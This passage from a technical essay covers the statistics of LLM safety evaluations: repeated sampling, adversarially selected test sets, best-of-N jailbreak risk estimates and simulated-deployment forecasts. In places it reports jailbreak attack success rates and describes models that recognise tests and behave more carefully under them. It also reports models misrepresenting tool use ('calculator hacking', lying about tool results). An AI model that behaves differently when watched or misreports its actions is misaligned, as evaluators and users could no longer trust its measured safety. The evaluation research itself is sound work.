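Much of the variance between items cancels when two models face the same suite, because an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Repeated draws then become valuable even for conclusions about a population. Miller calculates the smallest difference that a test with 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. It falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. (His calculation contains a slip. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the variance of the difference between the models' true scores is 1/12, not 1/9, and the figures become 12.9 and 6.8.)

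Miller's numbers are hypothetical, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise across many pairs of models. The noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and about six times as large for two training runs from the same checkpoint on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Wang used capability tests, but two versions of one model probably also share most of their weak points on a safety suite, so the same advice should apply there.

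If two models with failure probabilities like those of the invented suite are each run once, their failure counts have to differ by about 7 before the gap exceeds the usual 95% limit for chance. With ten runs each, a gap of just over 2 between their average counts is enough.

### Unequal numbers of draws

The identity fails when some items get more draws than others. Suppose an evaluator takes 10 draws on each of the 180 safer items and 100 on each of the 20 worst, which are of more interest. On average, 813 of the 3,800 responses fail. That is a raw failure rate of 21.4%, which would imply 43 failures per run of 200 items. Adding up the failure frequencies of the 200 items still gives 9.3 on average.

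This is an advantage of working item by item, but it requires no statistical model. An evaluator who prefers a rate can average the 200 item rates and get 4.66%. A statistical model is needed only when some items have no draws, because the evaluator must then estimate their failure rates from results on similar items or from other AI models.

Item records also improve the margin of error on a fixed suite, because repeated draws on an item show how much its results vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds its confidence intervals from disagreements between runs of the same task. In a replay of coding results with 1,100 responses per model configuration, its intervals were narrower than those of a uniform baseline in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The raw total is not enough to calculate these intervals because it does not show which failures came from the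 same task.

### Two models that fail 5% of the time

The strongest reason to estimate a failure probability for each item is that the estimates show how failures are spread across items. For example, on a suite of 100 items, Model A might fail each item 5% of the time, while Model B always fails the same 5 items and never fails the other 95. Over 100 runs, each model produces about 500 failures in 10,000 responses, so they have the same pass rate and the same expected failure count.

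The expected number of items that fail at least once in k independent attempts at each item is Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]. After 100 attempts, this is 100 × (1 − 0.95^100), or about 99.4 items, for Model A and 5 items for Model B.

| Attempts per item | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (100 items) | 5 | 40.1 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Model B (100 items) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Invented suite (200 items) | 9.3 | 32.0 | 83.5 | 155.9 |

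An attacker who keeps trying can get Model A to fail almost any item on the list. Model B fails only five items, but it fails them on the first attempt. A developer can study those five failures and fix them one by one, whereas Model A has a general weakness that no small group of items explains.

For the invented suite of 200 items, the raw failure rate of 4.66% barely narrows down how many items should be expected to fail at least once in 100 attempts. That expected count would be about 198 if all items were equally likely to fail, and 10 if the failures were as concentrated as possible. It is actually 83.5, up from 9.3 for a single run. Most of the increase comes from the 60 middle items, which contribute only 1.2 expected failures to a single run but account for 52 of the items expected to fail within 100 attempts.

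*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends summarizing this spread with one number, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that lies between items. It is 0 for Model A, 1 for Model B and 0.31 for the invented suite. It is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace the item probabilities, because suites with the same failure rate and intraclass correlation can have different numbers of failing items. A beta distribution that matches the invented suite on both gives 68 failing items after 100 attempts, compared with 83.5 for the invented suite.

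### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100 draws

An evaluator who has taken m draws per item can estimate the expected number of items that fail at least once in k draws, for any k up to m, without a statistical model. If c of the m draws on an item failed, a random batch of k of those draws contains no failure with probability C(m − c, k)/C(m, k). Subtracting this probability from 1 for each item and adding up the results gives an unbiased estimate.

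Beyond m attempts, the evaluator has to extrapolate. Putting the observed frequencies into the at-least-once formula gives too low a count, as it did for the invented suite with five draws per item. SABER, a method from researchers at the University of Rochester and Microsoft, instead fits a beta distribution to the item probabilities. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show that under such a distribution the share of requests that have not yet failed shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts N:

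share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after m attempts × (m/N)^α

Here α is the first parameter of the beta distribution, and it describes how many requests have probabilities close to zero. Of the requests still unbroken after m attempts, 69% remain unbroken after 10m attempts if α is 0.16, but only 15% do if α is 0.81. The evaluator directly measures the share unbroken after m attempts and uses the fitted distribution only for α, which makes the forecast less sensitive to a poor fit.

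Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two graders. They drew 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted success within 1,000 attempts from random subsets of 100. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the observed frequencies. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the table of results supports 1.66.) Three of the combinations, all against GPT-4.1-mini with the same grader, show how much the spread matters:

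| Attack | Rate for one attempt, from the fit | Actual rate within 1,000 | SABER | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM (generated suffixes) | 27% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (rewritten requests) | 20% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Random changes to letters | 15% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |

The attack with the highest success rate on one attempt is the least likely to succeed within 1,000 attempts. Randomly changing letters overtakes ADV-LLM after about 15 attempts. Ranking these attacks by their raw rates would mislead a developer worried about persistent attackers.

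SABER's predictions were too low more often than too high, and its worst forecast was 82.5% where the true figure was 88.6%. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations. It implies that every request fails eventually, so Feng and colleagues suggest adding a group with a failure probability of exactly zero for requests that a filter always blocks.

SABER can underestimate failures when the items' probabilities don't follow a beta distribution, as in the invented suite. With typical results from 100 draws per item, the observed frequencies predict that about 84 items will fail within 1,000 attempts and SABER predicts about 114, while the true number is 156. The 120 safest items each have a failure probability of 0.001, so most of them pass 100 draws and then fail within 1,000. SABER fits a single curve to all 200 items, and that curve places many of the safest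 ones much closer to zero. SABER is still clearly better than the observed frequencies, but a forecast for ten times as many attempts as were sampled needs a wider margin of error than SABER's average error on HarmBench suggests.

### One draw on more items

For the average failure rate in a population, new items are better than repeated draws if they cost nothing extra. *Language Model Maps*, a paper mainly about comparing models by their response probabilities, gives the argument in an appendix. With T responses in total and m per prompt, the variance of an average has the form

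(m × variance between prompts + variance within prompts)/T

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) concludes that m = 1 is best, because a larger m increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In the earlier table, 2,000 responses give a standard deviation of 0.94 when each comes from a new item and 1.84 when they come from 200 items.

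Good safety items are rarely free, since someone has to write each one and check its failure rule. If a new item costs r times as much as a graded draw, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

m = √(r × variance within items/variance between items)

With the invented suite's variances, this gives about 10 draws per item at r = 50 and one or two at r = 1.

Results on MMLU, a knowledge test, support spreading model calls across questions and wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared three designs that used the same number of calls. One used a pilot study to decide what to vary, adding new questions first and new wordings once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of this design. At larger budgets, the pilot-based design had about half the error of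 asking every question once in a single wording.

Messing found that the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score on 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Noise from asking the same grader again accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three wordings of the grading instructions and three graders would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The repeats were new verdicts on the same responses, so the result doesn't show how much generating new responses would help.

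One draw per item is a poor choice for forecasting repeated attempts, however many items there are. If each item in a large random sample gets one draw, Model A and Model B produce the same kind of data, with 5% failures and the rest passes. Telling them apart requires at least two draws on some items. With about 800 draws in total, Feng and colleagues got an average error of 2.98 points from 80 requests with 10 draws each, compared with 3.42 from 159 requests with 5 each and 3.46 from 40 requests with 20 each. An evaluator who wants both an average and a forecast could run every item once or twice and sample a random subset more heavily.

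### The case for the raw rate

The raw rate is easy to audit. A reader with the 2,000 graded responses can count the 93 failures and divide. To check an expected count from a statistical model, the reader has to rerun that model and often debate its prior.

An analyst has considerable freedom in choosing that prior, and the choice affects the total. The totals below all come from the same 93 failures, observed in ten draws on each of 200 items.

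| Prior applied to each item | Expected count |
|---|---|
| None (raw frequencies) | 9.3 |
| Weight of 10 draws, mean 0.001 | 4.75 |
| Jeffreys, weight of 1 draw, mean 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Uniform, weight of 2 draws, mean 0.5 | 24.4 |

A developer who chooses the prior after seeing the results could halve the expected failure count with one that sounds reasonable for a well-trained model. The raw pass rate can't be adjusted this way because it doesn't use a prior. Fitting the prior to the data, or committing to one before the test, removes most of the developer's freedom to change the count.

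The raw rate does need a sound margin of error, and the usual one is unreliable on small suites. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, with 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If nothing fails, the usual interval has zero width, which suggests certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval, which includes every rate p that satisfies

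|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wilson interval's margin depends on the candidate rate p, not the observed rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero when no items fail. If the 120 safest items all pass in one run, the interval for their failure rate is 0 to 3.1%.

A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did about as well in their tests. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior can be arbitrary, and they use a uniform one so that the data determine the error bars. They apply the prior once, to the model's overall rate, so with 93 failures in 2,000 responses it raises the expected count only from 9.3 to 9.4. An evaluator can therefore avoid false certainty after a run with no failures, without estimating any item's probability of failure.

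Raw rates can still be manipulated through the choice of items, wording, settings and grader. Messing cites a study of language models used as annotators, in which a malicious analyst could have reversed 68% of statistically significant effects by picking a convenient model and prompt. An expected count depends on all of these choices and on additional ones.

The raw rate is the better headline figure when the suite is fixed, every item has the same number of draws, and the question is about the average. Evaluators need item probabilities when the number of draws varies between items, when they weight some failures more heavily than others, or when someone will try the same request many times. If an evaluator publishes the number of draws and failures for every item, readers can compute either measure, with their own prior or none.

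## Test sets chosen because models fail on them

Many real test suites consist of adversarially selected items, which people kept because some model failed on them or because they expected one to. Adding up the failure probabilities still gives the expected number of failures per run of such a suite, but the total is a poor guide to how often the model fails elsewhere. It can also make one of two equally safe models look much worse than the other.

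### How people build such sets, and why

One method is to have people write items while a model answers them, and keep those it gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, is an early example. Its development and test sets contain only examples that a model answered wrongly and people then verified.

Evaluators can also filter an existing collection. For the GPT-5.2 system card, the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI took a set based on StrongREJECT and removed the examples on which all its models, including older ones, had been consistently safe. OpenAI drew another set, Challenging Prompts, from conversations with actual users and built it around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally.

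Developers want such sets because easy items stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI explains in GPT-5's system card that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard set, so the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Hard items give that signal with fewer draws. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to fail each item in the invented suite, and the evaluator takes one draw per item from each model. The expected gap between their failure counts is 1.5 standard deviations on the whole suite and 1.4 on the 20 worst items alone, so 20 draws per model are nearly as informative as 200.

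OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on the Challenging Prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", and repeated the warning for GPT-5.5. In September 2026, OpenAI still used challenging requests from production and human red-teaming to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Keeping the items that failed once

Suppose an evaluator runs the invented suite once, keeps only the items that failed, and then takes a fresh draw on each of them.

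| Number of items | p_i for each | Kept on average | Failures on a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| **200** | | **9.32** | **3.22** |

The model fails 4.66% of the items in the original pool. Its failure rate on the kept items is 100% on the draw that selected them, because every item it passed was removed. On a fresh draw, the same model fails 34.6% of the kept items (3.22/9.32).

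The fall from 100% to 34.6% is regression to the mean. The evaluator keeps an item partly because the model is prone to fail it and partly because of bad luck on one draw, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next draw. When a developer retests these items, about two thirds of the failures will disappear even if the model hasn't changed, so the developer could easily credit a fix that did nothing. The fair baseline for the new version is a fresh set of draws from the old version.

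The size of the effect depends on how much the items differ:

failure rate on a fresh draw = p̄ + Var(p)/p̄

As before, p̄ is the average failure probability and Var(p) is the variance between items. Model A from the previous section fails every item 5% of the time, so it would still fail the kept items only 5% of the time, because its earlier failures on them were due to chance. Model B would fail the kept items every time, because it always fails the same five items.

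Selecting items on several draws reduces the effect of luck. If the evaluator takes ten draws per item and keeps the items with at least two failures, about 20 items remain, and 19 of them come from the 20 worst. The remaining items have a failure rate of 40.5% on the draws used for selection and 38.1% on fresh draws.

Selecting items that were flagged as failures also selects items the grader got wrong. In the earlier grader example, 5.7 of the 14.1 flags per run were false alarms, so if an evaluator keeps every flagged item, about 40% of the set will be there because of a grader error. If some feature of those items reliably causes the error, the grader will repeat it on fresh draws.

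### A second model with different weak points

Fresh draws correct for luck, but the test set is still biased against the model whose failures were used to select it. Suppose a second model also has 9.32 expected failures on the 200 items, but its weak points are unrelated to the first model's. For the second model, the kept items are an ordinary sample of the pool, so it fails 4.66% of them, while the first model fails 34.6%. The second model looks more than seven times safer, although the two are equally safe on the full suite. If the evaluator had selected items using the second model's failures, the two percentages would have been swapped.

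With b_i for the second model's failure probabilities, its expected failure rate on the kept items is

Σ p_i b_i / Σ p_i

The false gap is smaller when the two models share more weak points. Successive versions of one model probably share many, and models from different developers probably share fewer.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) described the resulting incentive in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, before anyone had measured the bias on a large scale. They point out that a model can top the ranking on such a set "by simply producing different errors", because the set contains no examples that would expose the new ones. They add that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the model used for filtering already has them.

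Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, pointed out that anyone can build a test set on which a given imperfect model scores zero by collecting its mistakes. Similar models will also do badly on that set, whatever their ability, so the absolute score doesn't measure what a model can do. Bowman had in mind models that give the same answer every time. If a model samples its responses and each item was chosen because the model failed it once, its expected failure rate when retested is between its ordinary failure rate and 100%.

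### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an early and thorough measurement of the bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They applied a filtering algorithm called AFLite to four language-understanding datasets. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of random subsets of the data, then removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right. The researchers used each of 18 models in turn as the filter and tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

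Filtering with stronger models left examples that were harder for all models. On MNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model had filtered the set, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

Filtering hurt models most when they came from the same pretrained model as the filtering model. These models usually fell several places in the ranking of 18, unless they were already near the bottom, and none rose. The order of unrelated models also changed from filter to filter, but part of this was noise, because a few correct answers on the hardest sets could move a model several places.

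Human annotators agreed least on the hardest examples. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Safety suites have the same problem with borderline requests, where a "failure" may only mean that the model judged the request differently from the grader.

These models and tasks date from 2021, and the tasks had correct answers instead of safety rules, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the task. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging a set's difficulty by the model that filtered it. They also suggest filtering with several models at once. In the invented example, keeping every item that either model failed leaves about 18 items. Each model fails 19.3% of them on fresh draws, so the comparison between the two is fair again. But a third model with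 different weak points would still fail only 4.66%, and a developer's newest model is often such a model.

### Weighting by one over the chance of selection

An evaluator who knows how likely each item was to enter the set can undo the selection. Survey statisticians use the same method, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. If π_i is the chance of keeping item i, and x_i is 1 when the item fails on a fresh draw and 0 when it passes, then

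estimated expected count = Σ x_i/π_i, with the sum running over the kept items

Suppose item i enters the test set with probability π_i and the model fails it with probability p_i. If we count each failure 1/π_i times, the item's average contribution is π_i × p_i × 1/π_i = p_i, so the weighted total is correct on average.

Suppose the evaluator considers 20 items the riskiest because older models failed them, and keeps all 20, along with a random half of the middle-risk items and a random tenth of the safest.

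| Number of items | Chance of being kept | Kept | Expected failures among kept | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.012 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 8.00 | 1 | 8.00 |
| **200** | | **62** | **8.61** | | **9.32** |

The raw failure rate on the 62 items is 13.9%, three times the rate in the pool, but the weighted count is correct on average. Running 62 items instead of all 200 also loses little precision. The weighted count has a standard deviation of 2.9 failures, compared with 2.5 for a run of all 200 items and about 5 for 62 items picked at random. Deliberately choosing hard items is therefore good practice if the evaluator fixes and records each item's chance of selection in advance.

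The method works badly when some items have a tiny chance of being kept. If the evaluator keeps the items that failed on one draw, the chance of keeping an item is p_i, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Even with the exact values of p_i, the weights would be 2.5 for the worst items, 50 for the middle ones and 1,000 for the safest. In about 98% of cases, no middle or safest item would be kept and then fail again, so the estimate would depend only on the worst items. In the remaining cases, each such failure would add at least 50 to the total. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 14.

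Often nobody knows the probability that an item was selected for the test set. A red-teamer writes a prompt rather than drawing it from a list, so there is no selection probability to divide by.

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being selected. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI took a public collection of a million conversations and selected, for each type of harm, the 200 whose last user message scored highest on an automatic moderation model. The results therefore contain no information about failures on lower-scoring conversations, and the only remedy is to sample some of those as well.

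### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled production conversations uniformly, which makes all the weights equal. They then compared forecasts from this sample with forecasts from the Challenging Prompts.

Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The model awaiting release writes the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The share of responses with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur in real use. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

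The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations, stripped of account details, come from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The study excludes business and API traffic and conversations with file attachments. The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, such as lying about a tool's results.

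For nine of the content categories, the team also had results on the Challenging Prompts. To turn these into forecasts, they fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models:

ln(production rate) = α × ln(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

The fit is fragile because it estimates two parameters from three points. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed 0.0% of the Challenging Prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses in production. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

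GPT-5.4's published results show how loosely the two kinds of rate are connected.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts one column into the other. The failures also rank in a different order: in production, sexual content was the most common of them and violence was the second rarest.

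### Which forecasts were better

Williams and colleagues first checked whether each method predicted the direction of change from one model to the next. They had 27 cases, one for each of the nine categories in each of three releases.

| Change in production rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

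The figures of 92% and 54% come from the top row. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the comparison was a tie. Without extremism, simulation is correct in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. The evidence favours simulation, but 13 cases is a small sample, and an evaluator can tell which changes were large only after the release.

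GPT-5.4 was the main test of how well the methods forecast the size of the rates. Simulation forecast the rates more accurately than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047 on the team's overall score. The team had improved the simulation after the model's release, but they froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They do not call the result confirmatory because they found and fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

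The simpler assumption that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2 did about as well as the simulation. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories and worse in 9, and on average it was no improvement (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Over all releases, the simulated and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some faults are consistently more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

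Adding up the rates gives the expected number of failures per 100,000 responses. A response with two faults counts twice.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Nine content categories | All 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| From Challenging Prompts | 168 | |
| From simulation | 208 | 1,222 |
| No change from GPT-5.2 | 226 | 1,206 |
| **Observed** | **274** | **1,444** |

All the expected totals are too low. The ratio of observed to expected failures is 1.18 for the simulation on all 20 categories, 1.32 for the simulation on the nine content categories, and 1.63 for the Challenging Prompts.

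### Where the simulation went wrong

The largest error by ratio concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. This error would matter greatly to someone deciding about this one fault, but it affects the total less than the error for fabricated facts, where the forecast missed 195 cases per 100,000 even though it was too low by a factor of only 2.5.

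To find the cause of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from that model's own deployment. Any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates came from the simulated environment. The team compared this run with the one on GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users ask. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, no category would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated responses and the production system, and reports having fixed it.

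Tool replies are harder to simulate because search results and files may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, the team had another language model generate the replies, with access to the original run and the matching version of the code. When a model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. According to Futurum Group's market analysis *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra.

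OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and states that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias, as in the weighting example.

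Every member of the team works for OpenAI, which developed the models they studied, and outsiders can't check the results against the conversations, which are private. The grader was always GPT-5 Thinking, also an OpenAI model. Since it produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, the study tests how well one set of flags predicts another, and a mistake common to both would not show up as an error. Such mistakes could be large relative to the low failure rates being measured. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 good responses, and five of GPT-5.4's 20 observed rates are below 10 per 100,000.

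### The test with public conversations

Outside evaluators could apply the method to public data. The team tried it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models. Forecasts from this data were off from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons.

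Forecasts from public chat data are useful for conversations but much less useful for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended an earlier test of these forecasts to five OpenAI models and 19 categories of misalignment. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest, probably because the public dataset, WildChat, consists mostly of short exchanges without tools.

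Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found fault with their responses. They concede that this judge may be "marking its own homework" when it assesses other OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 could share GPT-5.4's preferences.

### Models that recognize a test

Selection usually makes a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make it look better. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, p_i depends partly on the test itself and differs from the failure probability in real use. Suppose a model recognizes the 20 worst items of the invented suite as tests, and its failure probability on them falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The expected count drops from 9.32 to 3.32, although the model's behavior toward users hasn't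 changed. More draws would not correct this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the failure probability under test conditions.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to label records of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for traditional tests of coding, mathematics and misconduct. The tests were often recognizable from exam-style questions and requests for a particular file. In a separate check, a monitor found reasoning about oversight or grading while the model worked in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the two groups of misconduct tests.

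A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that recognition. The team found that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in misconduct tests than in simulated conversations, but this finding relies on another model's judgement. The comparison also left out the Challenging Prompts. Those prompts come from real conversations, so test awareness is unlikely to explain why they forecast poorly. The way they were selected is a better explanation.

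A result with no failures needs particular caution if the model could recognize that it was being tested. In a September 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. Evaluators also can't assume that this awareness will cancel the effect of selecting items that models fail on, because there is no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size.

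### What a selected set can still show

A selected set is good evidence that a failure exists, because one confirmed failure proves that p_i is above zero for that item under those conditions, however the item was chosen. Red teaming originally served this purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as traditionally a source of qualitative information about weaknesses. Success rates came into wide use later.

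Such a set can also show whether a developer has fixed a known fault, provided that both versions of the model are tested on fresh draws. If the old version fails an item 40% of the time, an unchanged model would pass 20 draws in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts. If the failure probability is 0.02, an unchanged model would do so 67% of the time, and it takes about 150 passes in a row to bring that chance down to 5%. Even then, the developer may have fixed only these prompts, so the evaluator should also try new ones of the same kind.

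Finally, the kept items can guide the search for more failures. Someone who reads the nine or so failures from one run of the invented suite may notice that most share a template or a trick, and can then write more items that use it. This will turn up some of the 12 dangerous items that happened to pass, but the new items' failure rate will be just as unrepresentative as the kept set's.

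## From a test suite to expected incidents and risk scores

An expected failure count describes one run of a suite, in which each item comes up once. In real use, some situations occur millions of times a month and others hardly ever, so a forecast of incidents has to weight each failure probability by exposure, which is how often situations like the item occur. Some failures also do far more damage than others, so a risk score usually adds a weight for severity.

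### Weighting by exposure

Suppose an evaluator divides a product's use into kinds of situation. If kind k occurs N_k times a month and the model fails with probability p_k each time, then

expected incidents per month = Σ N_k p_k

Like the expected count for a suite, this total is right on average whether or not the failures are related.

A tempting shortcut is to multiply the suite's average failure rate by the total number of requests. This works only if the suite contains each kind of situation in the same proportion as the traffic, or if the differences happen to cancel out. For a product that receives a million requests a month, the invented suite's rate of 4.66% would give 46,600 incidents. But suppose nearly all of those requests resemble the suite's safest items:

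| Requests that resemble | Requests per month | Failure probability | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 120 safest items | 989,000 | 0.001 | 989 |
| The 60 middle items | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 |
| The 20 worst items | 1,000 | 0.40 | 400 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | | **1,589** |

The shortcut's answer is 29 times too high. The safest items cause about 1% of the failures in a run of the suite but 62% of the incidents, so their probabilities need the most precise estimates. With exposure included, the best way to divide a fixed number of draws among the kinds is in proportion to N_k√(p_k(1 − p_k)). This gives the safest kind 94% of the draws, compared with 17% when the evaluator wanted only the expected count for the suite. Grader errors also matter more, since a grader with a specificity of 0.97 would raise about 30,000 false alarms on this traffic.

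Errors in N_k affect the total as much as errors in p_k, and N_k can change in response to the model. If a trick for causing the worst failures spreads online and those 1,000 monthly requests become 50,000, the expected total rises to about 21,000, even though no failure probability has changed. The sum also leaves out situations the suite doesn't cover. A hundred million untested ordinary requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, would add 1,000 expected incidents.

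The shortcut can also underestimate the total. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, used automatic filters to find harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations, and a language model to rate how hard each would be to carry out. The two collections averaged 1.35 and 1.13 on a scale that runs up to 5. Requests in four benchmarks, including HarmBench and AdvBench, averaged about 1.5 times as high. Models also tended to comply more often with the easy requests. Among requests of medium severity, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 34% of the easiest and none of the hardest. A benchmark with too many hard requests would therefore underestimate how often such a model complies with the harmful requests people send.

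An evaluator with access to real traffic can avoid estimating each N_k separately by sampling conversations uniformly, as OpenAI did for its replayed conversations.

### Ninety prompts and 100,000 queries

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used the shortcut to compare models. The paper's method sends the same prompts to a model many times and multiplies the failure rate by an expected number of queries. It is named after tests that expose electronics to heat or vibration so that faults appear sooner.

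The 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, and GPT-4o mini labelled the resulting 9,000 responses per model. For two of the four models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Broadwater calculated incidents per 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

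| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Either of these or incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

The ratio changes because the models have different faults. About 14% of Gemma's responses neither explicitly refused nor were labelled harmful, while about 6% of GPT-OSS's were incoherent. The narrowest definition is probably best for someone worried about misuse, since incoherent text doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

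That definition is also the most sensitive to false alarms. If GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled 1% of acceptable responses as harmful and missed no harmful ones, the corrected counts would be about 4,400 and 260, and the ratio would be almost 17. Broadwater reviewed 100 labels by hand but did not correct the counts for grader errors.

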